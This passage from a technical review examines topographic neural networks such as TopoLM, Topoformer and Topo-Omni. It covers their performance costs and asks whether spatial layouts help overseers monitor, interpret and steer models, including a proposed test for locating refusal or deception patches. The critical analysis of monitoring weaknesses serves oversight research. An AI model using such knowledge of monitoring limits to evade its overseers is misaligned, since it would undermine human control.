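Spatial querying organizes the queries and keys, and a further change, spatial reweighting, organizes the values. After attention has combined the values, an ordinary transformer passes the result through a fully connected layer. Topoformer instead connects each output only to nearby inputs and starts with large positive weights. Neighbouring outputs share most of their inputs, so if all the weights are positive, the shared inputs raise and lower both outputs together. If the signs are random, these effects cancel out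 on average.

A one-layer Topoformer, trained to classify film reviews, developed separate areas for positive and negative reviews. The researchers then trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They used one attention head per layer because several heads would not have formed a common map. When they tested the model on eight sets of 76 sentences, the last layer had clear regions for animate and inanimate subjects, for concrete and abstract meanings, and for visual and motor content. Grammatical contrasts produced only weak patterns.

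Rathi and colleagues ran their noun and verb test on this model too. The model had a Moran's I of 0.66, higher than TopoLM's 0.48, even though only about 11% of its units had a statistically significant preference. Moran's I measures the order in a map and doesn't change if every t-value shrinks by the same factor, so a smooth map of very weak preferences can score well. Researchers have to check separately how selective the units are.

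Convolutional networks use the same filters everywhere in the image, so what a unit detects cannot vary smoothly from place to place. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2023) describes the All-Topographic Neural Network, or All-TNN, in which every unit learns its own weights for a small area of the layer below. A spatial loss penalises differences between each unit's weights and those of its neighbours to the right and below. After training on 1.5 million photographs, the first layer had a smooth orientation map, and the last had regions for faces, places and tools.

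Two control networks with the same local connections but no spatial loss developed no maps. Local connections alone produced maps in Topoformer, probably because its pooled queries and positive starting weights give neighbouring units a shared signal, whereas All-TNN's random starting weights do not.

All-TNN's orientation map was more varied at the centre, where photographs tend to show their subject, and more uniform toward the edges. When Lu and colleagues switched off half the units in uniform regions, the network kept 91% of its normal accuracy, but it kept only 58% when they did the same in varied regions. A function's area on the sheet is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The maps formed within a few passes through the data and then stayed stable while accuracy kept rising.

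### Adding a sheet to a pretrained model

Researchers trained all these networks from scratch, and even the largest are tiny by current standards. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, June 2026) introduces Topo-Omni, which instead starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model with about three billion parameters that handles text, images, audio and video. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has an image encoder and an audio encoder of 32 layers each, which feed a 36-layer language module.

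After each layer, they inserted a square matrix W that converts the layer's activations h into activations on a sheet, s = Wh. A second matrix, the pseudo-inverse of W, converts s back before the next layer. W starts out close to the identity matrix, so the model initially behaves as it did before.

If W is invertible, the two conversions cancel out. Training can then reorganize the sheet by changing W alone, without affecting what the next layer receives. That makes Topo-Omni partly a map added after training. But W can mix activations as well as reorder them, and Saha and colleagues found that mixing could separate functions that no regrouping of units could. Unlike the map Doshi and Konkle fitted to AlexNet, the sheet is also part of the computation, so changing a unit on it changes what the model does.

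AlKhamissi and colleagues joined all the layers' sheets into a single surface, with vision and audio side by side and language above them. They used TopoLM's loss with a slightly different nearness score, 1 / (distance + 1), and sampled 100 neighbourhoods at each training step. Because a neighbourhood can cross the border between two layers, or between vision and language, the loss pulls related functions together across these borders.

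The task loss trained Topo-Omni to reproduce captions that the original model generated for 4,364 videos. This keeps its behaviour close to the original's while the spatial loss, with α = 20, reorganizes the sheet. Topo-Omni performed about as well as the original on a test that combines images, audio and text.

The researchers tested the sheet with stimuli that neuroscientists use to find functional regions in the brain. The vision area contained clusters for faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written words. Parts of it also formed smooth maps of position in the visual field, though without clear pinwheels. The audio area had clusters for speech and for human voices, and neighbouring units there preferred similar sound frequencies. In the language area, groups of units responded more to sentences than to lists of non-words, more to arithmetic than to stories, and more to questions about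 people's false beliefs than to questions about outdated photographs. Some units in the language area were also selective for visual categories, so the borders between areas were not strict.

A version finetuned on the same videos without the spatial loss had about as many selective units, and they were about as selective, but scattered across the sheet. The spatial loss had therefore clustered the selective units without creating more of them. The difference in clustering was smaller on the language tests, probably because AlKhamissi and colleagues trained the sheet on video and audio but ran these tests with text.

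### Clusters with more than one job

None of these methods requires a cluster to do only one job. For example, a sheet might have two patches and encode two uncorrelated features with equal variance, f for whether a text is in French and g for whether it is about chemistry. In one layout, every unit in the left patch has activation f and every unit in the right patch has activation g. The correlation between units is then 1 within a patch and 0 across patches.

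The left patch could instead compute f + g and the right patch f − g. Units in the same patch still have a correlation of 1, and the covariance between the patches is the variance of f minus the variance of g, which is 0. All the correlations are unchanged, so the spatial loss of TDANN or TopoLM is too. But removing the left patch no longer removes only one function. The remaining patch gives 0 both for a French chemistry text and for an English text about something else, so the network can no longer distinguish them. The task loss might still favour one of the layouts. Weight losses don't distinguish the layouts either, because a patch in which every unit has the same mixture of two weight patterns is as smooth as a patch with only one.

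The trained models contain mixed clusters. In Topoformer, animate and inanimate sentences produce nearly the same overall pattern of activity, and the regions on the map reflect small deviations from it. The paper acknowledges that the model's units remain polysemantic. Topo-Omni's body cluster responds about as strongly to faces as to bodies. Its face cluster responds more strongly to faces than to other things, but only by 0.36 standard deviations on average. If the responses follow bell curves, a randomly chosen face would produce a stronger response than a randomly chosen non-face only about 60% of the time.

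The spatial losses don't specify where a cluster should form, either. Flipping a sheet left to right preserves every distance, so a map and its mirror image have the same spatial loss. A developer who trains a second model would have to search for its clusters again, though they may be easier to find than scattered units.

Rare functions are a particular problem for response-based losses, which depend on correlations across ordinary training data. A feature contributes to a correlation in proportion to its variance. A feature present in half of all tokens has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one of equal strength present in one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, 2,500 times smaller. Knowledge of how to make a nerve agent would be at least that rare in most training text, so a response-based loss would do almost nothing to keep the units that carry it close together on the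 sheet.

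## What a spatial layout costs and what it saves

Training under a spatial loss usually makes a network somewhat worse at its task, because the weights that predict best don't always give neighbouring units similar responses. How much worse depends on the method, its strength and how much of the network it organizes. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers use different units and baselines.

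### Language models trained from scratch

TopoLM gives the clearest measurement, because Rathi and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model with α set to zero. On text that neither model had seen, TopoLM's loss was 3.075 and the ordinary model's was 2.966. The gap looks small partly because the loss is a logarithm. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model this uncertain:

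TopoLM: e^3.075 = 21.65

Ordinary model: e^2.966 = 19.41

Ratio: 21.65 / 19.41 = e^0.109 = 1.115

TopoLM's perplexity is therefore 11.5% higher, but its layout is nearly perfect as measured by the spatial loss. Summed over all 24 sheets, that loss ended at 0.108, whereas random layouts would give about 24 × 0.5 = 12.

TopoLM also scored lower on BLiMP, a grammar test, with 71% against 76% for the ordinary model. BLiMP pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one and checks whether the model assigns the acceptable one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. TopoLM made about a fifth more errors than the ordinary model. It did better on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with 68% against 65%. GLUE requires finetuning on each task, and Rathi and colleagues kept the spatial loss on during finetuning. They suggest that this reduced overfitting, the tendency to memorize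 a small training set. If so, the gain comes from the finetuning and doesn't show that TopoLM learned more from its original training text.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that the layout comes at "virtually no cost". That may be fair for their purpose of testing a theory about the brain, but a developer would probably not ignore an 11.5% rise in perplexity, because developers use much of their compute to reduce perplexity.

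TopoLoss seems to hurt language models' performance less than TopoLM's loss does. Deb and colleagues applied it to two types of model with about 125 million parameters each. On BLiMP, the GPT-Neo models scored about as well as an ordinary one, and the NanoGPT models scored slightly worse. The difference between the two methods may arise because TopoLoss organized only the first layer of each MLP block, whereas TopoLM's loss constrains everything the blocks add to the residual stream.

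### Percentages in image classifiers

Deb and colleagues also compared TopoLoss with TDANN on a ResNet-18. The TopoLoss networks learned from labelled photographs and TDANN from unlabelled ones, so they compared each one's accuracy with that of an ordinary network given the same kind of training. TopoLoss lowered accuracy by 3% when applied in the same eight places that TDANN organizes, while TDANN lowered it by 6%. Applying TopoLoss to all 19 convolutional layers lowered accuracy by 7%.

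At the strongest setting, TopoLoss reduced accuracy by 25%. Deb and colleagues contrast this with a 41% drop for LLCNN-G, an earlier network with local connections. Each layer of LLCNN-G averages every unit's activation with those of its neighbours on the sheet, giving nearer neighbours more weight, and the network uses no spatial loss (Qian, Dehghani and colleagues, 2024, *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization*).

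Deb and colleagues don't say whether these drops are percentage points or fractions of the original accuracy. The table shows what each reading would imply, starting from the 69.57% accuracy that Qian and colleagues report for an ordinary ResNet-18.

| Network | Reported drop | Accuracy if the drop is in points | Accuracy if the drop is relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLoss, eight places | 3% | 66.6% | 67.5% |
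| TopoLoss, strongest setting | 25% | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| LLCNN-G | 41% | 28.6% | 41.0% |

The ambiguity hardly matters for the 3% drop, but the 41% drop is a problem on either reading. Qian and colleagues report 53% accuracy for their Gaussian version, LLCNN-G, which is 16.6 points below the ordinary network, a relative drop of 24%. Deb and colleagues cite a later version of the work, whose network may have performed differently. But if 53% is right, TopoLoss at its strongest was no more accurate than LLCNN-G, although Deb and colleagues claim that even their worst ResNet-18 was much better.

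They also report that a ResNet-50 trained with a weak TopoLoss roughly matched an ordinary ResNet-18. This improves on earlier topographic networks, but a ResNet-50 has more than twice as many parameters as a ResNet-18.

The effect of a spatial layout on accuracy may depend on the architecture. In *Topographic Vision Transformers*, Shah and Yamins (2025) applied TDANN's type of spatial loss to the attention layers of a vision transformer and found no drop in accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs. Their transformer is several times larger than a ResNet-18, so it may have had spare capacity.

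### Longer training

A topographic network can be as accurate as an ordinary one but take more resources to train. Truong and Hasson took a pretrained ResNet-34, added a layer of 256 units on a 16 by 16 sheet, and finetuned the whole network to recognise 100 categories. Accuracy was 88.9 to 89.3% with either their weight loss or their response loss, and 89.2% with neither.

The ordinary networks reached their best validation loss after an average of 27.6 passes through the data. The topographic networks took between 33.6 and 42.8 passes, or 22 to 55% more. Each group had only five networks, and their timing varied a lot. Deb and colleagues report an overhead of 1 to 2% for TopoLoss, so the extra passes could lengthen training far more than calculating the spatial loss does.

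When Truong and Hasson trained smaller networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the layout reduced accuracy by up to 2%. On handwritten digits, the weakest settings raised accuracy slightly.

### Why Topo-Omni is a weaker test

AlKhamissi and colleagues report no measurable drop in accuracy for the much larger Topo-Omni. It scored 43.78% on OmniBench, a test that combines images, audio and text. The version they finetuned without a spatial loss scored 43.70%, and the original Qwen model scored 43.35%. However, the test could have missed a modest drop. On questions about sound events, Topo-Omni scored 1.5 points higher than the version without a spatial loss, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

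Topo-Omni also had an easier task than TopoLM, which had to learn language while keeping its sheets spatially organized. Because Topo-Omni started from Qwen and trained on Qwen's own captions, it only had to preserve existing abilities. An unchanged copy of Qwen would have scored close to the best possible task loss. Training could also improve the map by adjusting only the conversion matrices, without changing what the layers computed.

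The result shows that developers can add a sheet to a finished model with little downside. It doesn't show that a model can learn the same abilities while training with a spatial loss without any downside, and AlKhamissi and colleagues leave training from scratch to future work.

Adding a sheet may still be the more relevant option for a developer who already has a capable model, since it avoids a second pretraining run. But it makes the model slower. If a layer's activations have d entries, the conversions multiply them by two extra d × d matrices. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, so this adds roughly a sixth to the arithmetic. If the two matrices cancel exactly, the developer could remove them for ordinary use and put them back to inspect the model.

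### Why small-model costs don't extrapolate

TopoLM and the TopoLoss language models have only around 125 million parameters. Deb and colleagues expect no difficulty in applying TopoLoss to larger models. To predict how much performance those models would lose, researchers would need scaling curves for both topographic and ordinary models, showing how loss falls as training compute increases.

An invented curve shows why one pair of models isn't enough. Suppose an ordinary model's loss is

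1.8 + 1.166 × C^(−0.1),

where C is its training compute as a multiple of what TopoLM's ordinary counterpart used. At C = 1 the loss is 2.966, as Rathi and colleagues measured, but the rest of the curve is made up. On this curve, an ordinary model would reach TopoLM's loss of 3.075 with 41% of the compute, so TopoLM's compute ratio is 0.41.

With 10,000 times as much compute, the gap in loss would shrink from 0.109 to about 0.04 if the compute ratio stayed at 0.41. If the gap stayed at 0.109 instead, the ratio would fall to 0.12, and an ordinary model could match the topographic one with about an eighth of the compute. The small models' results are consistent with both outcomes. The gap could also disappear, if larger sheets have more room to keep different functions apart, or grow, if larger models learn many more features that don't fit a smooth map, and the results don't rule out either.

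Deb and colleagues trained NanoGPT models on between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and the gap on BLiMP didn't seem to widen with more data. The models were all the same size, so the experiment didn't test how the gap changes with the number of parameters.

### Effective dimensionality

The benefit that researchers report most often is lower effective dimensionality, a measure of how many independent directions a layer's activations vary along. To calculate it, they record the activations for many inputs and find a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently. If the variances along these directions are λ₁ to λₙ, then

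effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

Four directions with equal variance give 4² / 4 = 4. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 10² / 52 = 1.9, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

Deb and colleagues found that networks with smoother maps had lower effective dimensionality, with correlations of −0.85 for their image models and −0.96 for their language models. They argue that the layout causes this reduction, rather than worse performance, because performance did not correlate significantly with dimensionality. But for the image models that correlation was 0.64, with a p-value of 0.06. With so few networks, the lack of significance is weak evidence that performance is unrelated.

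The measure can also be misleading, as Truong and Hasson found with their ResNet-34. They calculated it for the original activations and again after rescaling each image's activation vector to the same length.

| Spatial loss | Strength | Original activations | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| Similar responses | 0.3 | 1.03 | 49.2 |
| Similar responses | 1.0 | 1.01 | 44.3 |
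| Similar weights | 0.3 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Similar weights | 1.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

Under the response loss, some images raised the activity of nearly every unit and others lowered it. This made neighbours' responses highly correlated, which was enough to satisfy the spatial loss. Because this shared signal accounted for almost all the variance, the network seemed to have collapsed to a single dimension, yet it could still distinguish 100 categories. The signal carried little information about the category, and when Truong and Hasson removed it by rescaling the activations given to the classifier, accuracy fell by only about 2%. Under the weight loss, rescaling made almost no difference, so that loss had actually compressed the network's representations.

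Lower dimensionality may give overseers fewer directions to examine, but it also leaves less room for features to have their own directions, so the network may drop some features or make them overlap more. The loss of a rare feature wouldn't show up in the dimensionality measure, because rare features contribute so little variance.

### Pruning and compression

Deb and colleagues tested whether topographic networks are easier to shrink. They first pruned networks by changing as many as 80% of their weights to zero, starting with the smallest. Topographic networks lost less performance than ordinary ones at the same level of pruning. A weight of zero still takes up space unless the software skips it, so they also tried reducing the number of weights.

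This second method shrinks a layer's sheet so that one set of weights replaces those of several neighbouring units. To keep a fifth of the weights, it divides the sheet's height and width by √5, or about 2.2. The layer calculates outputs for the smaller sheet, enlarges the result to the original size and adds each unit's own bias. This loses little information if the neighbours already had similar weights.

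Removing 80% of the weights in the organized layers reduced GPT-Neo from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million, a cut of 19%. The savings are limited because these layers contain only about 29 million parameters (23.3 million / 0.8). Performance held up best in the models with the strongest TopoLoss. The project's web page, TopoNets, reports that NanoGPT models also showed no significant drop in performance with 20% of the parameters left in these layers. The same procedure reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks to zero.

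Ordinary models did worse under this compression, but the comparison favours TopoLoss because the order of units in an ordinary layer is arbitrary, so shrinking its sheet averages the weights of unrelated units. A fairer test would first move similar units together, or train an ordinary model with 102 million parameters from scratch. The redundancy that makes compression possible could also make an overseer's work harder, because removing some of a patch's units might leave its function intact.

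### Robustness to noise and attacks

Truong and Hasson found that robustness depends on whether the spatial loss makes weights or responses similar. They added random noise to the weights that connect the topographic layer to the classifier. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by up to 5% in networks with the weight loss and by up to 20% in those with the response loss. In the ResNet-34, only the weight loss made the network more robust than an ordinary one.

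Averaging may explain the advantage. If k units carry the same useful signal, their combined signal grows in proportion to k, while independent errors in their outgoing weights add up only in proportion to √k. Under the response loss, much of the shared signal is the overall rise and fall in activity, which does little to identify the category.

In the small networks, the response loss usually gave the most protection against image noise. In the ResNet-34, both losses helped with two kinds of random noise and with images whose centre was covered, but the ordinary network usually did best when random pixels turned black or white.

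Truong and Hasson also tested the ResNet-34 with adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a mistake. They used a simple attack that shifts every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the ordinary network, 25% of 100 typical images resisted every shift they tried, compared with up to 36% under the response loss and 50% under the weight loss. When the attack succeeded, it needed about the same size of shift in every network.

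Qian and colleagues tested LLCNN with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and found that it resisted small changes better than an ordinary ResNet-18. Resistance increased as the network averaged over larger neighbourhoods. But the Gaussian version was much less accurate on unaltered photographs, by 16.6 points.

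## Whether spatial layout helps people read, monitor and steer a model

A developer might accept a less accurate network if its layout made it easier to inspect. Gautam Ranka, Shubham Pandere and Aiden Ross D'souza used activation patching and sparse autoencoders to test whether layout has this benefit in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026). Their main result is encouraging, but it may have little to do with the units' positions.

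### Patching the most active units

Ranka and colleagues trained nine copies of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs in 100 categories. Three copies had no spatial penalty, three had a weak one (α = 0.1) and three had a strong one (α = 1). The researchers laid out the 384 outputs of each attention block on a 16 by 24 sheet, and the penalty pushed neighbouring units on the sheet toward similar incoming weights.

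They call this penalty TopoLoss and credit *TopoNets* to the wrong researchers. The penalty differs from the blurred-copy loss that Deb and colleagues applied to MLP blocks, so the results may not hold for their method.

For each of 20 categories, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units in a middle layer that responded most strongly to photographs in that category. They then ran the network on a photograph from another category, replaced those 16 units' activations with the ones from a photograph in the chosen category, and measured how much the output changed. They divided this change by the change they got from doing the same with 16 random units.

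| Penalty | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 10.60 steps | 61.2% |
| Weak | 2.27 | 10.53 steps | 61.4% |
| Strong | 2.79 | 9.95 steps | 59.6% |

Even without the penalty, the most active units moved the output 1.68 times as much as random ones. The strong penalty raised this ratio by 66% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

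The statistical evidence is weaker than p < 0.0001 suggests. Ranka and colleagues got that figure by treating 60 combinations of category and network as independent data points, but anything unusual about a network can affect all 20 of its categories. When the researchers compared averages for whole networks, they got p = 0.082. The increase is probably still real for ViT-S, because the three strongly penalized networks had similar ratios (2.53, 2.89 and 2.97) and a test with only three networks per setting could easily miss a real effect.

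The result didn't carry over to a smaller, four-layer transformer, where the ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 with the weak penalty and 1.12 with the strong one. The reason for the difference is unclear because Ranka and colleagues trained only one small network per setting, and the strong penalty made that network's weights more than three times as large as usual.

### Whether position explains the result

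Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units in each "topographic cluster" by activation, not position, and checked afterwards whether the units were close together. Under the strong penalty, the average distance between units in a cluster was 6.1% shorter than in the ordinary networks, a statistically significant difference.

The units were still far from forming a cluster. Sixteen random positions on this sheet are 10.6 steps apart on average, while units in a solid 4 by 4 block would average 2.1. The strong penalty moved the units about 8% of the way from the first figure to the second. They may have formed several tight groups in different parts of the sheet, which the average wouldn't show, but the researchers didn't test for that.

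The weak penalty's effect is a bigger problem for the spatial explanation. The weak penalty produced about half of the total increase in the ratio without bringing the units measurably closer together (p = 0.66), so something other than proximity must have caused at least that part.

The penalty may have made activity more uneven across units. Patching a unit has a larger effect when its activation changes more. Suppose all units influence the output equally, and patching changes a typical unit's activation by 1 but changes the activation of each of the 16 most active units by 2. The ratio is then about 2, wherever those 16 units are. If the penalty increases their change to 3, the ratio rises to about 3 with no change in the layout. This explanation is speculative, but the strong penalty did increase the typical size of the weights in ViT-S by 27%, so it changed more than their arrangement.

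A penalty of this kind can bring related units together. Truong and Hasson found that units with correlated responses were closer together in small image classifiers trained with their weight loss than in ordinary networks. On handwritten digits, though, the distances were shortest at moderate strengths of the loss and grew again as it became stronger.

### Units and autoencoder features stay mixed

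Ranka and colleagues also measured how selective each unit was. They calculated the entropy H of a unit's activation across the 100 categories, which is high when the unit responds to many of them, and compared it with the maximum possible entropy:

selectivity = (maximum H − H) / maximum H.

A unit that responds to only one category scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all 100 scores 0. The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strong one. A unit would score 0.234 if it responded equally to 100^(1 − 0.234) ≈ 34 categories and not at all to the others. The strong penalty reduced this equivalent number of categories by less than one.

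This layer was a hard place to look for selective units, because the individual outputs of an attention block needn't mean anything in an ordinary transformer. The score would also miss a unit that responds only to stripes, because stripes occur in many categories. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation and suggest that the penalty organizes groups of units without changing how selective each unit is, so that scores for single units miss a real gain in interpretability.

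That would help overseers only if the groups were selective. The patching test measured how far the output moved, but did not compare the effect on the chosen category with that on the other 99. If each unit responds to dozens of categories, patching 16 units could disturb many categories at once. The measure also did not account for direction, so a patch that moved a score the wrong way counted as much as one that moved it the right way.

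The autoencoder results are harder to interpret. With the strong penalty, the average number of active features fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134, and the share of features that were almost never active rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. Ranka and colleagues interpret these changes as tentative evidence of less superposition.

However, more than a thousand active features is far too many for a sparse description of 384 numbers. The counts also conflict with the stated method, which allows exactly 32 active features at a time. The researchers trained another set of autoencoders with a different method and more images, but those features had selectivity scores of only 0.021 to 0.026, equivalent to responding equally to about 90 of the 100 categories. They were much less selective than the units they were supposed to disentangle. The autoencoders probably did not learn meaningful features, in which case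 the number of active ones is weak evidence about superposition.

Lower accuracy could also explain the drop. Across the nine networks, accuracy accounts for 72% of the variation in the number of active features. The strongly penalized networks were the only ones with clearly lower accuracy and clearly fewer active features, so nine networks are not enough to separate the two explanations. Ranka and colleagues say they would need to compare networks of equal accuracy to do so.

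Compression is another possible cause. Deb and colleagues found that smoother maps tend to have lower effective dimensionality. Similarly, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variance here fell 15%, from 167 to 142. An autoencoder may need fewer features to describe activations that vary in fewer directions, even if every unit remains as mixed as before. But compression can't be the only cause, because under the weak penalty the number of directions fell slightly while the number of active features rose slightly.

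### A test that would isolate position

A better experiment would choose units by position. A 4 by 4 window fits in 273 places on a 16 by 24 sheet. For each category, researchers could use one set of photographs to find the window that responds most strongly. They would then build comparison sets from units scattered across the sheet, matching each unit in the window with one elsewhere that responds about as strongly and varies about as much.

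Next, they would patch the window and the scattered sets using new photographs, and record the effect on the chosen category and on the other 99. If the window moved the chosen category more, or the others less, its position would be useful to an overseer. If the window and the scattered sets did equally well, the penalty might still concentrate influence in a few units, but an overseer would have to find those units one by one, as in an ordinary network. If no window responded nearly as strongly as the 16 most active units, that would mean the category's units were not together in one place on the map.

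Researchers should repeat the test in ordinary networks, where positions are arbitrary and windows should therefore perform as well as scattered sets. They would also need to test more than three networks per setting.

### Monitoring a blurred map

A map might also allow coarse monitoring, in which an overseer tracks the average activity of each patch instead of individual units. Suppose 16 units carry the same signal, and every unit on the sheet has independent noise of equal size. If the 16 units fill one 4 by 4 patch, the patch's average keeps the full signal and has only a quarter of the noise. If they are in 16 different patches, each patch's average has the same reduced noise but only a sixteenth of the signal. In compression experiments by Deb and colleagues, their language models still worked when neighbouring units shared weights, which suggests that averages can preserve much of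 what a topographic layer computes.

Rathi and colleagues blurred TopoLM's activations to imitate a brain scanner, which measures many neurons at once. Each blurred value was a weighted average of nearby activations, with the weight falling to half its peak one grid step from the centre. They then used Moran's I to measure how strongly noun and verb preferences clustered.

| Model | Individual units | After blurring |
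|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary model | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Blurring brought TopoLM's score closer to the 0.96 that Rathi and colleagues calculated from human brain scans. But it raised the ordinary model's score even more, although that model's layout is arbitrary, so the difference between the two models shrank from 0.37 to 0.21.

Blurring creates apparent order because neighbouring averages include many of the same units. If every unit's preference were random and independent, this blur would give side-by-side positions a correlation of about 0.7 and diagonal neighbours about 0.5. Moran's I weights all eight neighbours equally, so the expected score, ignoring edge effects, is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. The ordinary model's score after blurring is therefore about what noise would produce. Readers of a blurred map should compare it with a map of the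 same units, shuffled and then blurred in the same way.

Clustering scores also don't measure how well a patch works as a detector. Rathi and colleagues came closer to testing this when they looked for language-responsive clusters in TopoLM. They compared each unit's responses to 160 sentences with its responses to 160 strings of non-words. Starting with the most selective unit in a layer, they added its most selective neighbours one at a time until the next one was no longer significantly selective. They then repeated the process for the remaining units and discarded clusters with fewer than ten units.

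On new text, the clusters were more active for sentences than for non-words, and more active for real sentences than for sentences whose main words had been replaced with invented ones. The brain's language areas are also more active for sentences than for lists of unconnected words, but the clusters weren't. An overseer who used them to detect coherent sentences would get false alarms from word lists. The ordinary model also failed to match the brain, so the spatial layout probably didn't cause the problem, though it didn't solve it.

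Brain scanners blur activity because they can't record every neuron, but a developer can read every activation in a model exactly and build a detector from well-chosen neurons anywhere in an ordinary network. Coarse monitoring would save some storage and computation, but Rathi and colleagues didn't measure whether it catches anything that such a detector would miss.

### Clear pictures of small differences

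Topoformer's maps are easy to look at, with distinct regions for animate and inanimate subjects, for example. But the researchers coloured each unit by the p-value of the difference between its responses to the two kinds of sentence being compared, so a tiny but consistent difference can produce a strong colour. The colour scales also differ between maps, so the brightest colours represent p-values of about 10⁻¹⁰ on the maps for meaning but only 0.01 on most of the grammar maps.

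Activity for animate and inanimate sentences overlaps heavily in Topoformer, but also in an ordinary version of the model and in an off-the-shelf one. *Topoformer* acknowledges that the dimensions that organize the map were hard to interpret, and suggests combining topography with methods that extract cleaner features.

The researchers trained classifiers on the models' activations to identify which kind of sentence each model had processed. The classifiers did about as well with the ordinary model as with Topoformer, so the layout had apparently changed where the information was without making more of it available. Each test used only about 15 sentences, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

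This modest gain came with lower scores on the GLUE language tests. Topoformer averaged 75.3, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary model that also had one attention head per layer and 78.1 for one with several. The maps may still help people notice patterns they weren't looking for, but *Topoformer* does not test whether people with a map find more patterns or find them faster.

### Stimulating part of a map

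If related units are close together, an overseer might be able to steer a model by changing the activity in one area, without identifying every unit involved. Neuroscientists do something similar when they stimulate or suppress a small area of an animal's cortex. *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects* (Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) simulated these interventions in TDANN, the image network whose deepest layer has patches for faces and other categories.

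The researchers used TDANN to simulate electrical stimulation, which raises neural activity, and two techniques that suppress it, one using a drug and the other using light. They set the size and spread of each effect from earlier recordings of neurons, without fitting them to the animals' behaviour. They then tried to reproduce the results of five tests of primates' ability to recognize objects, detect faces, identify faces and judge whether a face was male or female. TDANN reproduced the main qualitative result in all five tests, but in only one when its layout was random.

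The layout clearly mattered for these interventions. Mehrer and colleagues give a formula for the stimulation that shows why. The change in a unit's activity at distance d from the electrode is

min(30 + γf, 200) × e^(−d/λ),

where f is the number of pulses per second, γ converts the pulse rate into activity, and λ sets the spread, which increases with the current. If λ is 1 millimetre, a unit 1 millimetre away receives 37% of the change at the electrode, and a unit 2 millimetres away receives 14%. The stimulation therefore affects every unit nearby, whatever its function. On a map, many of those units have similar functions, while in a random layout they don't.

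An overseer doesn't have this limitation, because software can change any set of units in a model without changing their neighbours. To find out whether a map helps with steering, researchers would have to compare stimulation of TDANN's face patch with changes to the face-selective units in an ordinary network, wherever those are. They would also have to measure side effects. Schrimpf and colleagues judged the model by whether it behaved like a primate, not by whether stimulation changed one behaviour and left the others alone.

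Mehrer and colleagues tried to visualize what stimulation does. They trained a linear conversion from the 25,088 activations in TDANN's deepest layer to the 512 numbers that control an image generator. They stimulated the centre of a face-selective region while the network processed pictures of other things. In one resulting image, a cat's tail turned into a second face, and in another, a bear's face grew. Stimulating areas with little face selectivity did not reliably add or enlarge faces.

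These images suggest that a region's label can predict the effect of stimulating it, which a map of responses alone can't show. But Mehrer and colleagues report the effect only "in several cases" and don't say how often stimulation failed. The images also depend on the generator, so they don't show how stimulation would change TDANN's performance on a task.

The researchers also used TDANN to choose where to stimulate the brains of two monkeys as they matched images. In one experiment, sites with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual effects, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 for the two animals, but stimulation did not significantly shift their choices overall. In a later experiment with only one of the monkeys, stimulation did shift its choices (p = 0.043), but the predicted and actual effects were barely correlated (r = 0.09). The researchers did not compare the sites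 TDANN selected with randomly chosen ones. These results offer some support for using a model to steer a brain, but little evidence about steering the model itself.

Rathi and colleagues point out that each layer of the language model TopoLM has its own map, so simulated current can't spread from one layer to the next. To steer a function that spans several layers, an overseer would have to find and change a separate patch in each.

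### Deception, refusal and hazardous knowledge

These experiments involved photographs of objects and faces, nouns and verbs, and simple properties of sentences. None tested deception, refusal or hazardous knowledge. Topoformer, TopoLM and the language models that Deb and colleagues trained would be poor subjects for a test of refusal, because they learned only to predict words in ordinary text, not to turn down requests.

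Topo-Omni is a better candidate because it started from a model that could already follow instructions. But its spatial loss used activity from videos, so it probably did little to place the units involved in refusal near each other.

To test for a refusal patch, researchers could compare harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones. They could choose the patch using some kinds of harm and check whether it also responds to others, then switch it off to see whether the model stops refusing but keeps its other abilities. Deception would be harder to test because it isn't a kind of input. Researchers would need cases in which the model gives a false answer because it lacks the right one, and others in which it gives the same false answer despite having the right one. In both tests, the patch would have to outperform a probe that can use any unit in the layer.

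## Penalties that push a network to split into modules

Modularity penalties add to the training loss for certain connections between units, whereas a spatial loss arranges the units without limiting which of them can connect. If a group of units ended up with almost no connections to the rest of the network, an overseer could study it separately, or switch it off and expect everything else to keep working.

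### The normalized cut

To measure how well a network splits, researchers treat it as a graph. Each unit is a point, and each weight is a link between two points, with a strength equal to the weight's size regardless of its sign. For a group of units X, let cut(X) be the total strength of the links that leave the group. Let vol(X) be the total strength of all the links attached to its units, counting a link inside the group twice, once for each end. The normalized cut of a network divided into k groups is

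cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + cut(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ).

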